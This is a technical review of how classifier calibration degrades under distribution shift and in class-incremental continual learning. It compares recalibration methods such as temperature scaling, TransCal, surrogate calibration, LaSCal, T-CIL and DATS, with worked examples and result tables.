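Training runs that differ only in their random seed can have nearly equal error rates on data like the training set and very different ones on new data. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter speech-recognition model on 460 hours of audiobooks, using six seeds. All runs started from identical weights, so the seed affected little more than the order of the data and the random switching-off of units during training. The share of words that the runs got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobook recordings and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. The best run on the audiobooks was the worst on Common Voice. An eight-billion-parameter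 version, trained with three seeds, showed the same pattern, with variations of 0.06 and 2.66 points. Increasing the training data to 960 hours and including more varied recordings reduced but did not eliminate the seed's influence on the error gaps between groups of speakers. More passes over the same 460 hours did not reduce that influence.

This adds a source of uncertainty to model comparisons that ordinary error bars leave out. Those bars usually reflect only the choice of test examples, so they don't account for the chance that a model was trained with an unlucky seed. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds the variation between seeds to a statistical test for medical imaging models. In its simulations, a model then needs a larger lead over its rival to be judged better.

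## How much calibration is lost after a shift, and what recalibration without labels restores

Researchers measure how much calibration a model loses after a shift by testing it on a labeled target dataset. They withhold the labels from the model and any recalibration method until they compute the final calibration error. The loss ranges from negligible to very large. Recalibration without target labels has removed more than half of the error in some of these tests and more than doubled it in others.

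### Calibration worsens as the shift gets stronger

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was an early large comparison of seven ways to obtain a confidence, using networks trained on images, messages from online discussion groups and advertising records. The two simplest used the softmax output of a single network, one with temperature scaling on source data and one without. Another was *dropout*, which switches off random units while the network is in use and averages the outputs of many passes. An *ensemble* averages the probabilities of several networks, here ten, trained from different random starting weights. The other three methods put a probability distribution over some or all of the network's weights, or applied dropout only near the output.

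Ovadia and colleagues distorted the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring them or adding noise, at five intensities each. In the advertising records, which are used to predict clicks, they replaced a growing share of the categories with random ones. The table gives the ECE in percent. The first number is the median across the shifted versions of each dataset, and the second is the 75th percentile.

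| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Ad clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7 / 28.8 | 10.2 / 16.4 | 9.7 / 13.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 / 18.0 | 7.2 / 12.9 | 11.3 / 14.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 / 17.4 | 4.3 / 10.9 | 8.5 / 11.6 |
| Ensemble | 3.7 / 11.0 | 3.2 / 5.3 | 10.0 / 14.1 |

Accuracy and calibration both fell as the distortion grew, with every method tested. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted and slightly distorted photographs, but its calibration error rose steeply as the distortion increased further. On the advertising records, it was worse than no recalibration. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that better calibration on source data does not usually mean better calibration after a shift.

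Ensembles did best on the images because their confidence drops when their members disagree, even if nobody has detected a shift. Suppose five networks each classify photographs as "cat" or "dog" with a confidence of 0.9. If all five label a clear photograph "cat", the average probability of "cat" is 0.9. If three label a blurred photograph "cat" and two label it "dog", the average for "cat" is (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1) / 5 = 0.58. Size alone doesn't explain the benefit, because doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't improve calibration under medium and strong shifts. Most of the gain came with the first five networks.

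In the same example, an ensemble will fail if all five networks rely on surgical ink to recognise skin cancer. They will make the same mistake on a cancerous lesion without ink, and their average prediction will be as overconfident as any one network's. On the advertising records, the ensemble's ECE was no better than the single network's, although its Brier score was better.

### Newer architectures lose less

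Two years later, Minderer and colleagues made similar measurements on their 180 image models. Calibration again worsened with the severity of the corruption, but both before and after temperature scaling, it worsened more slowly for Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer, neither of which is a convolutional network. These models' ECE grew so little compared with their number of wrong answers that Minderer and colleagues considered the lost accuracy the bigger practical problem. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones of the same family on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but in most families they were better calibrated on heavily corrupted photographs.

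The two studies agree that shifts damage calibration. They compared different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether source calibration is a guide to target calibration. Ovadia and colleagues mostly kept the network fixed and varied the method of obtaining a confidence. Minderer and colleagues varied the network and found that the best models on ImageNet, judged by accuracy and calibration together, were also the best on several natural shifts. A different architecture can change what the network learns about images. Fitting a temperature lowers the source calibration error without changing what the network has learned, so there is little reason to expect the improvement to last on other data.

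A low ECE on the source data is therefore some evidence in favour of an architecture, but much weaker evidence if it was achieved by fitting a temperature. It may be no evidence for choosing between copies of the same network. For example, the reliability diagrams of D'Amour and colleagues' two retina models differed only on the unfamiliar camera.

It is unclear why some architectures stay better calibrated under shift than others. Minderer and colleagues tested whether the amount of pretraining explained the differences between architecture families by comparing versions of one ResNet pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the three versions had nearly the same ECE on ImageNet, at 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 respectively.

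### Eight realistic shifts

Results on artificial corruptions, such as blurred photographs, do not always hold for natural shifts. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful evidence on natural shifts in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. Four tasks were medical, with shifts to mammograms from new scanners, chest X-rays from another hospital system, retina photographs from other countries, and tissue slides from hospitals with different staining. The others included shifts to animal photographs from new locations and from photographs to sketches and paintings. Some models started from random weights, and others from large pretrained models such as CLIP and DINOv2.

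Roschewitz and colleagues tested five training objectives, including the ordinary log-loss, in combination with a range of methods that adjust the confidences after training. *Label smoothing* softens the training labels, which with two classes become 0.975 and 0.025 instead of 1 and 0. *Entropy regularisation* favours predictions that spread probability over the classes. Among models trained from scratch and not adjusted afterwards, the combination of the two gave the lowest ECE after the shift on seven of the eight tasks. On two of them, its ECE was half that of the log-loss. After recalibration, however, no objective was consistently better than the log-loss.

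What helped most in that step was a set of pictures that had nothing to do with the task. For temperature scaling, the procedure is:

1. Take the labelled source images that would normally serve to fit the temperature.
2. Add about a tenth as many photographs of textures.
3. Label each texture with equal probability for every class, to express that no answer is right.
4. Fit one temperature to the combined set.

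Suppose a two-class network always produces a gap of 2 between its logits, giving a confidence of 0.88, and is right on 88 of 100 source images, so the fitted temperature is 1. If ten texture photographs with the same gap are added to the set, each counts as half right, so the best confidence falls to (88 + 5) / 110 = 0.85 and the temperature rises to 1.18. The network is now slightly underconfident on source data, but if a shift lowers its accuracy, the lower confidence will be closer to its actual accuracy.

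Adding unrelated pictures of textures when fitting the temperature improved calibration after the shift on all eight tasks, including the medical ones, whose images look nothing like textures. But it sometimes substantially raised calibration error on the source data. Energy-based calibration also uses unrelated pictures, but fits a separate temperature for each image. Ordinary temperature scaling did at least as well when given the same pictures, so the gain apparently came from the pictures rather than the more complicated formula. Density-aware calibration, which adjusts the temperature according to how far an image lies from familiar ones, helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

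Roschewitz and colleagues also built ensembles of three models, which were better calibrated after a shift than their individual members. Scaling each model before averaging gave better calibration on shifted data, while scaling after averaging gave better calibration on source data. This is likely because averaging lowers confidence where the models disagree, and a temperature fitted afterwards on source data undoes that reduction. Adding texture photographs often made the ensembles worse calibrated, perhaps because the photographs and the averaging together lowered confidence too much.

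Based on these results, the paper recommends starting from a pretrained model. For a single model, it recommends temperature scaling with a small set of unrelated images. For an ensemble, it recommends scaling each member on source data alone and then averaging their predictions. Special training objectives are worthwhile only if no recalibration step will follow. Ensembles of pretrained models gave the best results overall, but they take several times as much compute to run.

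Two findings from Roschewitz and colleagues appear to conflict with those of Minderer and colleagues. First, pretraining clearly improved calibration, even among Vision Transformers of the same size. But Roschewitz and colleagues compared models with and without pretraining on shifted data, whereas Minderer and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining and used ordinary ImageNet photographs. Second, among the models trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated. The benefit of size under a shift may depend on large-scale pretraining, though neither study tested that.

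### Weighting the source examples

None of the methods in that comparison uses target data, but users often have plenty of unlabelled target inputs. Importance-weighted calibration uses those inputs to train a classifier to distinguish source from target images. It then uses the classifier's output to weight each labelled source image, and fits the temperature to the weighted images.

Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, tested two versions. CPCS, from *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, minimises a weighted Brier score. TransCal, from *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, minimises a weighted ECE with extra terms to reduce bias and variance. The table gives the ECE on the target data, in percent. Salvador and colleagues proposed the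 methods in the last two rows.

| Method | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch | Office-Home | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 8.8 | 22.3 | 14.0 | 22.8 |
| Temperature scaling on source | 4.8 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 23.0 |
| CPCS | 5.3 | 38.8 | 13.9 | 22.3 |
| TransCal | 12.3 | 52.2 | 11.3 | 27.2 |
| Surrogate temperature scaling | 4.7 | 15.9 | 12.5 | 14.1 |
| Surrogate adaptive calibration | 4.4 | 10.7 | 14.3 | 17.2 |

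ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected test set that closely resembles the original. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings of the same classes. The Office-Home figures are averages over 12 shifts between image styles, such as from clip art to photographs. The VisDA figures are averages over six models for a shift from computer-generated to real images.

On the drawings, TransCal more than doubled the error. The overlap condition fails because hardly any photograph resembles a black-and-white drawing. The source-or-target classifier therefore separates the two almost perfectly, so nearly all photographs get a weight close to zero, and the few with larger weights determine the temperature. Salvador and colleagues attribute the poor weights to the large difference between source and target.

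TransCal had the lowest average error on Office-Home. The networks there had already been trained on unlabelled target images, using a method that makes the internal representations of source and target images more alike. That should make the overlap condition more realistic. But the VisDA networks were trained similarly, and TransCal was the worst method on them. A user without target labels would have had no obvious way to tell the two cases apart.

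### Making the source data harder

The two surrogate methods avoid weights. They rest on the idea that a network may respond to one kind of degraded image much as it responds to another. *Surrogate adaptive calibration* works as follows:

1. Take labelled source images that the network has not seen in training, and make five more copies of the set, each more heavily pixelated than the last.
2. Fit a separate temperature to each of the six sets, which is possible because pixelating a picture doesn't change its label.
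3. Compute the network's mean confidence on the unlabelled target images.
4. Find the set with the closest mean confidence and use its temperature.

For example, the mean confidence might be 0.80 on the clean set, 0.70 on a moderately pixelated one and 0.55 on a heavily pixelated one, with fitted temperatures of 1.2, 1.5 and 2. If the mean confidence on the target is 0.57, the method uses a temperature of 2. About 100 target images were enough to choose the temperature. *Surrogate temperature scaling* pools all six sets and fits one temperature to them, so it needs no target images. In the tests on artificial corruptions, it improved calibration under strong corruptions but worsened it under mild ones. The adaptive version improved calibration under strong corruptions without worsening it under mild ones.

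Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, build a harder version of the source data without altering any images. They keep every image the network misclassifies and one correctly classified image for every ten misclassified, so the network's accuracy on this "hard" set is 9%. They fit an ordinary calibrator to the full source set and a second one to the hard set, then take a weighted average of the resulting logits. The weight on the ordinary calibrator is the network's mean confidence on the target divided by its mean confidence on the source. If these are 0.60 and 0.80, the weight is 0.75. If the ordinary calibrator multiplies the logits by 0.8 and the hard one by 0.2, the combination multiplies them by 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. On data like the source, the weight is close to 1, so the result is almost the same as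 using the ordinary calibrator alone.

The next table gives the ECE in percent for a ResNet-152 and shows why adapting to the target is useful. The basic calibrator, Spline, fits a smooth curve to the relation between confidence and accuracy. "Noisy images" is an earlier method that fits the calibrator to source images with added noise, regardless of the target. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because an earlier ResNet misclassified them.

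| Method | ImageNet-V2, easiest version | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 4.3 | 24.6 | 17.9 | 50.9 |
| Spline on source | 1.3 | 19.6 | 13.1 | 45.4 |
| Spline on noisy images | 9.3 | 8.0 | 2.9 | 32.4 |
| Spline with adaptive ensemble | 1.1 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 31.1 |

Fitting to noisy images greatly improved calibration after the large shifts, but on the easiest target set it left the network worse calibrated than no recalibration. The adaptive method improved calibration on all four target sets. The gains were smaller with temperature scaling instead of Spline. For example, the calibration error on the sketches fell from 15.8% to 10.4%.

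Both adaptive methods apply too little correction when the network's confidence doesn't fall along with its accuracy. For example, the skin-cancer model that relies only on ink is right only half the time in the clinic where no lesion has ink, but its confidence stays at 0.9. Surrogate adaptive calibration would therefore choose the clean set and change nothing.

On Office-Home, mean confidence may also have stayed high, leading surrogate adaptive calibration to choose the clean set. This would explain why its ECE exactly matched that of ordinary temperature scaling in four of the 12 shifts, including the shift from artworks to clip art, where both had an ECE of 28.08%. The same weakness was milder on ImageNet-A, but an ECE of 31% is still very large. Zou and colleagues found that their formula for the weight was further from the best possible value on the hardest target sets. They also warn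 that confidence may be a poor measure of the shift when someone has deliberately manipulated the images.

### When only the class frequencies change

Label shift is a change in how common each class is, which pixelated images simulate poorly. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) derives a way to estimate calibration error on the target data. The same group later turned that estimate into a recalibration method in *LaSCal*, short for label-shift calibration.

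In the flu clinic example, 10% of January patients both had flu and received a flu probability of 0.8 from the software. Flu's share of patients fell from 50% in January to 10% in July, so the importance weight for flu is 0.2. If the symptoms within each class are unchanged, 0.2 × 10% = 2% of July patients have flu and receive 0.8. Without testing anyone, the clinic can count all the July patients who receive 0.8, and they make up 6.5% of the total. So 2 / 6.5, or 31%, of them have flu, and the software's 0.8 is too high by 0.49.

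LaSCal repeats this calculation for every class and every bin of predicted probability. It then tries different temperatures and keeps the one with the smallest estimated error. It gets the class weights from the kind of confusion-matrix calculation the clinic used to estimate how common flu was.

LaSCal changes only the temperature, so it never changes the predicted class and could not lower the software's 0.8 to the correct 0.31. Correcting the class probabilities for label shift does make this change.

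Popordanoska and colleagues tested LaSCal on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in which some classes are ten times as common as others, and on Amazon reviews and wildlife photographs. Within each target set, all classes were equally common. The table gives an error summed over all classes, so the figures are not comparable with the ECE or between datasets. EM-BCTS calibrates the model on source data and then repeatedly refines an estimate of the new class frequencies.

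| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Amazon reviews | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 10.62 | 70.47 | 19.19 | 19.36 |
| Temperature scaling on source | 4.88 | 28.54 | 6.10 | 17.33 |
| TransCal | 6.53 | 56.37 | 10.25 | 14.67 |
| EM-BCTS | 4.39 | 26.43 | 3.05 | 19.31 |
| LaSCal | 4.63 | 5.87 | 3.38 | 14.71 |

LaSCal beat source temperature scaling on all four datasets, though another method was slightly better on three of them. Its result on CIFAR-100 looks very strong but calls for caution. Popordanoska and colleagues noticed that the fitted temperature there was much higher than with other methods, and suspected the optimisation was responsible. Another possible explanation is that a very high temperature gives each of the 100 classes a probability close to 1%, which is perfectly calibrated for every class when all classes are equally common. Such predictions are as uninformative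 as the constant forecasts that earlier scored so well on ECE. A score such as the log-loss would show how much information the probabilities still contained.

The estimate of calibration error is useful even without a new temperature. On tissue slides, it stayed close to the true error even when the ratio of healthy samples to tumours changed from 5:1 in the source to 1:4 in the target. It tended to be too high with only 1,000 examples, and Popordanoska and colleagues suggest about 4,000 for an accurate estimate. The estimate's accuracy also depends on the weights, which are unreliable for classes with few source examples. If the symptoms change along with the frequency of flu, the step from 10% to 2% in the example is no longer valid. LaSCal still did better than source temperature scaling on reviews by new users and photographs from new locations, where both the inputs and the class frequencies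 had shifted.

### Changing the training instead

The methods so far adjust a finished network. Two recent proposals build the correction into training.

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) note in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that covariate shift doesn't always harm calibration. They prove that calibration carries over exactly when, among inputs that receive the same predicted probabilities, the average true probability of each class is the same in source and target. The classifier of sharp and blurred photographs violates this condition, because the average probability of a right answer at confidence 0.8 falls from 0.8 to 0.7 as blurred photographs become more common. The condition is much less demanding than requiring the source and target inputs to look alike overall.

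To turn the condition into a training objective, Dong and colleagues add a second output layer to the network, which estimates the true class probabilities from source labels. They sort source and target inputs into bins by the main output's confidence, then compare the second layer's average estimates for source and target in each bin. In the photograph example, the difference would be 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. Training reduces the sum of these differences together with the ordinary log-loss. The approach needs no importance weights, so a target very different from the source cannot produce the extreme weights that ruined TransCal on the drawings.

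The weak point is the second layer, which is trained on labels only for source inputs and uses the same internal features as the main output. For the skin-cancer model, it would presumably learn from the ink too and estimate a 0.9 probability of a right answer in both settings. The difference would be zero, so training would correct nothing. The condition also ensures only that the model is as well calibrated on the target as on the source, so its source calibration has to be good already.

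Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) use no target data in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*. They assume that shifts mostly affect the fine detail of an image, such as its grain or texture, and that networks become overconfident by relying on that detail. In each round of training, they therefore remove fine detail from a random share of the images, using the block-by-block calculation from JPEG compression. This encourages the network to rely on larger shapes but tends to make it underconfident on ordinary source images.

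To prevent that, they compute two gradients at each step, one from the main loss on the mixed images and one from a calibration loss on the unfiltered ones. A gradient is a list of how much a loss would change with each of the network's weights, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. If a step based on the main gradient would increase the calibration loss, they remove the part of that gradient that conflicts. Suppose there are two weights, the main gradient is (1, −1) and the calibration gradient is (0, 1). A step against the main gradient would raise the second weight, which would worsen calibration. Removing the conflicting part leaves (1, 0), so the step changes only the first weight.

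Zhang and colleagues report a 40% reduction in a variant of the ECE on tissue slides from different hospitals, where differences in staining are part of the shift. Their guarantee covers calibration on the source data, and only for small steps. There is no similar guarantee for calibration on the target if the shift affects something other than fine detail. For example, the filter would not remove broad ink marks around a lesion, and a change in how common a disease is does not involve image detail at all. In tasks where the diagnosis depends on fine detail, removing that detail could also reduce accuracy.

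### When high confidence no longer picks out the right answers

Even perfect recalibration may not help a user tell which of a model's answers are more likely to be wrong. Suppose that, after a shift, a network is right on 60% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.9 and on 60% of those it gives with confidence 0.7. The correct calibrated confidence is 0.6 for all of them. A user knows how many errors to expect, but can't use the confidence to decide which cases to send to a person. With two classes, temperature scaling can't fix this, because it leaves the order of the confidences unchanged. With more classes it can change the order somewhat, but it uses no information about which answers have become less reliable.

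Ovadia and colleagues measured accuracy among only the most confident answers. One test used networks trained to assign DNA sequences to ten groups of bacteria, which were right about 80% of the time on those groups. The researchers then mixed in sequences from 60 groups that the networks had never seen. Ensembles did best, but even they were right on less than 65% of the answers they gave with a confidence of at least 0.9. This figure depends on the share of sequences from unfamiliar groups, since any answer about them is wrong.

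Calibration and ranking can deteriorate to different degrees. On the advertising records, most of the rise in the Brier score came from worse calibration, and a smaller part came from weaker separation of clicks from non-clicks. The ensemble lost its ability to separate them faster than the other methods did, but its calibration held up better at most levels of shift, as measured by the Brier score's calibration component.

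## Calibration when a classifier keeps learning new classes

In continual learning, unlike in the cases so far, the classifier changes along with the data. Each round of training alters its scores for every image, including images of classes it learned earlier, so a temperature fitted before the latest round may no longer calibrate it well. Fitting a new temperature is difficult because engineers usually keep only a few labelled examples of the old classes, to save storage or protect privacy.

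In *class-incremental learning*, each task brings new classes. After each task, the classifier must choose among all the classes it has learned so far, without being told which task an image belongs to. *DATS* (Serra and Buettner, 2025) gives the example of a hospital classifier that first learns the most common skin lesions and later, as data accumulate, the rarer ones.

Classification is much harder when the network isn't told which task an image belongs to. *TriRE* (Vijayan, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports results for a network that learned CIFAR-10 a few classes at a time with no protection against forgetting. Its accuracy was 61% when it knew the task and chose only among that task's classes, but 20% when it had to choose among all ten. With a replay buffer of 200 images, the figures were 91% and 45%.

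Mistakes on old classes can also be very confident. Suppose the earlier cat-and-dog network gave a photograph of a cat the logits 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", and then trains only on trucks and ships. This training rewards high scores for the new classes but never penalises those scores on photographs of cats. The old logits for the photograph might stay the same while the new ones are 4 for "truck" and 0 for "ship". The network then predicts "truck" with confidence 0.85.

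### One temperature for two tasks

Suppose that for every test photograph, this network gives one class a logit of 3.3 and the other three classes 0, so its confidence is always 0.90. It correctly classifies 90 of 100 photographs of trucks and ships, so it is calibrated on the new task, but it correctly classifies only 40 of 100 photographs of cats and dogs.

If engineers fit a temperature on trucks and ships alone, they get 1, which changes nothing. If they have labels for all 200 photographs, minimizing the log-loss gives a temperature of about 1.9, which lowers every confidence to 0.65. This equals the overall accuracy, but the network is still overconfident by 0.25 on the old task, cats and dogs, and is now underconfident by 0.25 on the new task, trucks and ships. Correcting both takes separate temperatures, 4.8 for the old task and 1 for the new one.

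| Temperature | Confidence, old task | Confidence, new task | ECE, both tasks pooled | Mean of the two tasks' ECEs | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for all | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.290 |
| 1.9 for all | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.228 |
| 4.8 for old, 1 for new | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.165 |

The pooled ECE can't distinguish the second row from the third, because the errors on the two tasks cancel. Some researchers therefore calculate the ECE for each task separately and average the results. *SAMix* (2025), which is about improving calibration during training instead of afterwards, reports this average after the network has finished training on its last task. It also reports a score that counts only overconfidence, which is more dangerous than underconfidence in high-risk uses.

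### The first systematic study

Li and colleagues made the first systematic study of calibration in continual learning, which earlier papers had mentioned only in passing. They used four benchmarks. Three were image datasets split into tasks: CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, and handwritten digits (Split MNIST) and satellite images of land types (EuroSAT) in five tasks of two classes each. In the fourth, the network had to predict which move a trained game-playing program would choose in five Atari games, one game per task. The possible moves were the same throughout, so this benchmark added new data but no new classes.

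The table compares plain fine-tuning, which takes no precautions against forgetting, with replay and DER++. It gives the ECE in percent over all tasks at the end of training, before any recalibration. DER++ is a form of replay that also stores the network's logits for each example when the example enters the buffer, and penalises later changes from them. Joint training, which uses all the data at once, is the benchmark for what is possible without forgetting.

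| Training | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 | EuroSAT | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 4.5 | 14.6 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| DER++ | 2.0 | 36.5 | 11.3 | 12.5 |
| Replay | 3.8 | 38.4 | 11.1 | 48.9 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 70.3 | 72.4 | 76.6 | 34.6 |

Replay usually gave a much lower calibration error than plain fine-tuning, but the error was still well above that of joint training except on the digits. On Atari, replay raised accuracy from 21% to 29% but made calibration worse. A method that reduces forgetting therefore may not keep confidence in line with accuracy.

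Li and colleagues then tested five calibration methods. Entropy regularisation during training did little to help. With replay on Split CIFAR-100, the ECE rose from 38.4% to 39.3%. The other methods adjust the logits after each task. Besides temperature scaling, they include *vector scaling*, which multiplies each class's logit by its own number and adds a constant, and *matrix scaling*, which lets every logit influence every other. In the same setting, temperature scaling lowered the ECE to 23.7% when fitted on the newest task alone, but vector and matrix scaling fitted the same way raised it to about 50%. The fifth method, Replayed Calibration, changes the examples used for the fit.

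### Confidence falls more slowly than accuracy

Li and colleagues illustrated the problem with a drawing of a network whose confidence on cats falls much faster than its accuracy as it learns new tasks. If the network started out calibrated, it would become underconfident. In *MT-CC*, Yun, Choi and Han (2026) measured the opposite when they tracked accuracy and mean confidence on the first task of each of three datasets during training with a replay buffer. The third dataset, Tiny-ImageNet, has 200 classes of small photographs. The table gives both measures as percentages for the first task's test images.

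| Dataset | After the first task | After the middle task | After the last task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.8 / 96.1 | 72.7 / 92.1 | 20.4 / 91.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6 / 92.6 | 42.4 / 79.1 | 30.8 / 75.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 70.6 / 88.5 | 9.1 / 68.7 | 4.7 / 69.8 |

On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy on its first task fell by 78 points, while its confidence fell by 5. The network was slightly underconfident on that task just after learning it, but overconfident by 71 points at the end of training.

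Li and colleagues' own measurements settle the conflict, because they contradict the drawing, which was only an illustration. After plain fine-tuning on Split CIFAR-100, their network classified 8% of the test photographs correctly. In an underconfident bin, accuracy exceeds confidence, so the gap between them can't be larger than the accuracy itself. Underconfidence could therefore account for at most 8 points of the network's 72.4% ECE, and overconfidence must account for the remaining 64 or more.

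Confidence does fall on old tasks, as the drawing shows, but by less than accuracy does. Serra and Buettner also found that mean confidence was clearly higher on the newest task than on earlier ones. Yun and colleagues found that the gap between confidence and accuracy on CIFAR-100 generally widened over time, but at different rates for different tasks and not always steadily.

### Replayed Calibration

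By the tenth task of Split CIFAR-100, the newest held-out examples cover only ten of the hundred classes. Replayed Calibration adds examples of the others:

1. Before training on a task, hold out some of its labelled examples.
2. Train the network on the rest, with or without an ordinary replay buffer.
3. Fit the temperature, vector or matrix on the new held-out examples together with a separate buffer of held-out examples from earlier tasks.
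4. Add some of the new held-out examples to that buffer, and continue to the next task with the fitted adjustment left in the network.

The network's ordinary training never uses the examples in the separate buffer, so its confidence on them better reflects its confidence on new images.

Leaving the adjustment in place for the next task can raise or lower the network's accuracy. Temperature scaling doesn't change a finished network's answers, but here the next task's training starts with logits already divided by the fitted temperature, so the network learns different weights. Li and colleagues chose this design after a trial with DER++ and matrix scaling on Split CIFAR-100. When they removed the extra layer before each new task, the network forgot what it had learned and had to learn it again.

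In their results, the buffer lowered the ECE in 34 of 36 comparisons of the same adjustment with and without it, so their claim that the method "always improves calibration" on all four benchmarks is nearly true. The ECE rose from 1.25% to 1.43% for DER++ with temperature scaling on Split MNIST, and from 26.4% to 29.2% for plain fine-tuning with vector scaling on Atari. Each figure comes from only three training runs, so both increases could be due to chance.

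Users may care more about the comparison with no recalibration, where Replayed Calibration was worse in five of the 36 cases. With DER++ on EuroSAT, for example, vector scaling with the buffer gave an ECE of 15.5%, compared with 11.3% for the unadjusted network. The buffer removed much, but not all, of the calibration error that vector scaling had added.

A lower ECE also sometimes came with a large loss of accuracy. The table shows four results on Split CIFAR-100, in percent.

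| Training and adjustment | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Replay, none | 40.4 | 38.4 |
| Replay, temperature scaling | 23.2 | 23.7 |
| Replay, temperature scaling with Replayed Calibration | 15.3 | 14.6 |
| DER++, matrix scaling with Replayed Calibration | 37.3 | 8.5 |

With replay, Replayed Calibration reached the same ECE as joint training, but the network classified only 15% of photographs correctly instead of 40%. Li and colleagues describe this as a trade-off that users need to consider. For most purposes, the better calibration would not justify the loss of accuracy. The trade-off also seems avoidable, since the network in the last row was both much more accurate and better calibrated. The later methods fit their temperatures without feeding them back into training, so they don't change the network's answers.

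### T-CIL: making the stored examples harder

Replayed Calibration needs held-out examples of every old class, and the network can't learn from those examples. Hwang, Kim and Whang (2025), in *T-CIL*, found that reserving a quarter of the replay buffer for calibration lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 56.3% to 53.6%.

Engineers could instead fit the temperature on the replay buffer, but the network has trained on those examples many times and gets almost all of them right. Fitting on them would therefore give a very low temperature and push confidence towards 1. Held-out examples of the newest task are also a poor substitute. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, the temperature fitted on them moved further from the temperature that worked best across all classes as tasks accumulated.

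T-CIL makes the stored examples difficult again with *adversarial perturbations*, small changes to an image's pixels that push the network towards a chosen wrong class. The method calculates whether raising each pixel's value would make the wrong answer more or less likely, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that makes it more likely. The remaining problem is to find the right ε for old tasks when there are no held-out examples to check it against. The procedure is:

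1. Fit a temperature on held-out examples of the new task. Suppose it is 1.5.
2. Take the stored examples of the new task and push each one towards the class that is farthest away in the network's internal representation, which is the hardest mistake to cause. Adjust ε until these examples also give a temperature of 1.5.
3. With the same ε, push each stored example of an old task towards the nearest wrong class, which is the easiest mistake to cause.
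4. Fit one temperature on all the perturbed examples. Because the old ones now produce more errors, it will be above 1.5.

The method assumes that the network is less accurate on old tasks than on the new one, and that the difference between easy and hard mistakes roughly reproduces that gap. Hwang and colleagues found that on CIFAR-100, the accuracy gap between old and new tasks grew from 38 to 60 points between the fifth and tenth tasks. The gap in errors on the perturbed examples was smaller but also grew, from 18 to 44 points. Calibration depends heavily on how the wrong class is chosen. The full method had an ECE of 5.7%, compared with 15.1% with random classes and 16.4% with the nearest class for every example.

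The next table gives the main results, in percent, for a network trained with replay. After each task, Hwang and colleagues measured the pooled ECE over all classes learned so far, then averaged these values over the sequence of tasks.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 28.2 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Temperature scaling on the new task | 24.0 | 16.3 | 19.4 |
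| T-CIL | 17.7 | 5.7 | 8.1 |

T-CIL did less well when the training method had already corrected part of the imbalance between old and new classes. One such method, WA, rescales the new task's logits after training. On Tiny-ImageNet, adding T-CIL to WA raised the ECE from 11.0% to 11.4% with ten tasks and from 10.1% to 19.6% with 20 tasks. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the rescaling conflicts with T-CIL's assumption about which tasks need the stronger perturbation. Users can't detect such a failure without labelled examples of the old classes, which T-CIL's intended users don't have.

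### DATS: a temperature that depends on distance

T-CIL and Replayed Calibration with temperature scaling both produce a single temperature for all tasks. Serra and Buettner fitted a separate temperature to held-out examples of each task and found that the best value varied among old tasks and was lower for the most recent ones. Their method, DATS (distance-aware temperature scaling), is designed to estimate how far a group of images is from the newest task and set the temperature accordingly.

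Like Replayed Calibration, it needs a buffer of held-out examples from every task. For each class, it averages the network's internal representations of the examples to get a *prototype*, a typical point for that class. The distance of an old class is one minus the cosine similarity between its prototype and the closest prototype in the newest task, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The temperature is then

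temperature = base + weight × distance

with the base and the weight fitted on the buffer by minimising the Brier score. In the example of cats and trucks, a base of 1 and a weight of 3.8 would give the required temperatures of 1 for the new task, at distance 0, and 4.8 for the old one, at distance 1.

In use, DATS matches each image in a batch to the nearest prototype, then selects the most frequent classes until they cover at least 60% of the batch. It averages the distances of those classes and applies the resulting temperature to every image in the batch.

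This assumes that the images in a batch come from the same task. That was true in the experiments because Serra and Buettner processed each task's test set separately. If a batch mixed cats with trucks, all its images would get the same temperature, and the original problem would return. Serra and Buettner acknowledge that the classes they pick may represent the data less well when the stream changes quickly. A hospital that receives common and rare lesions in random order would have such a stream.

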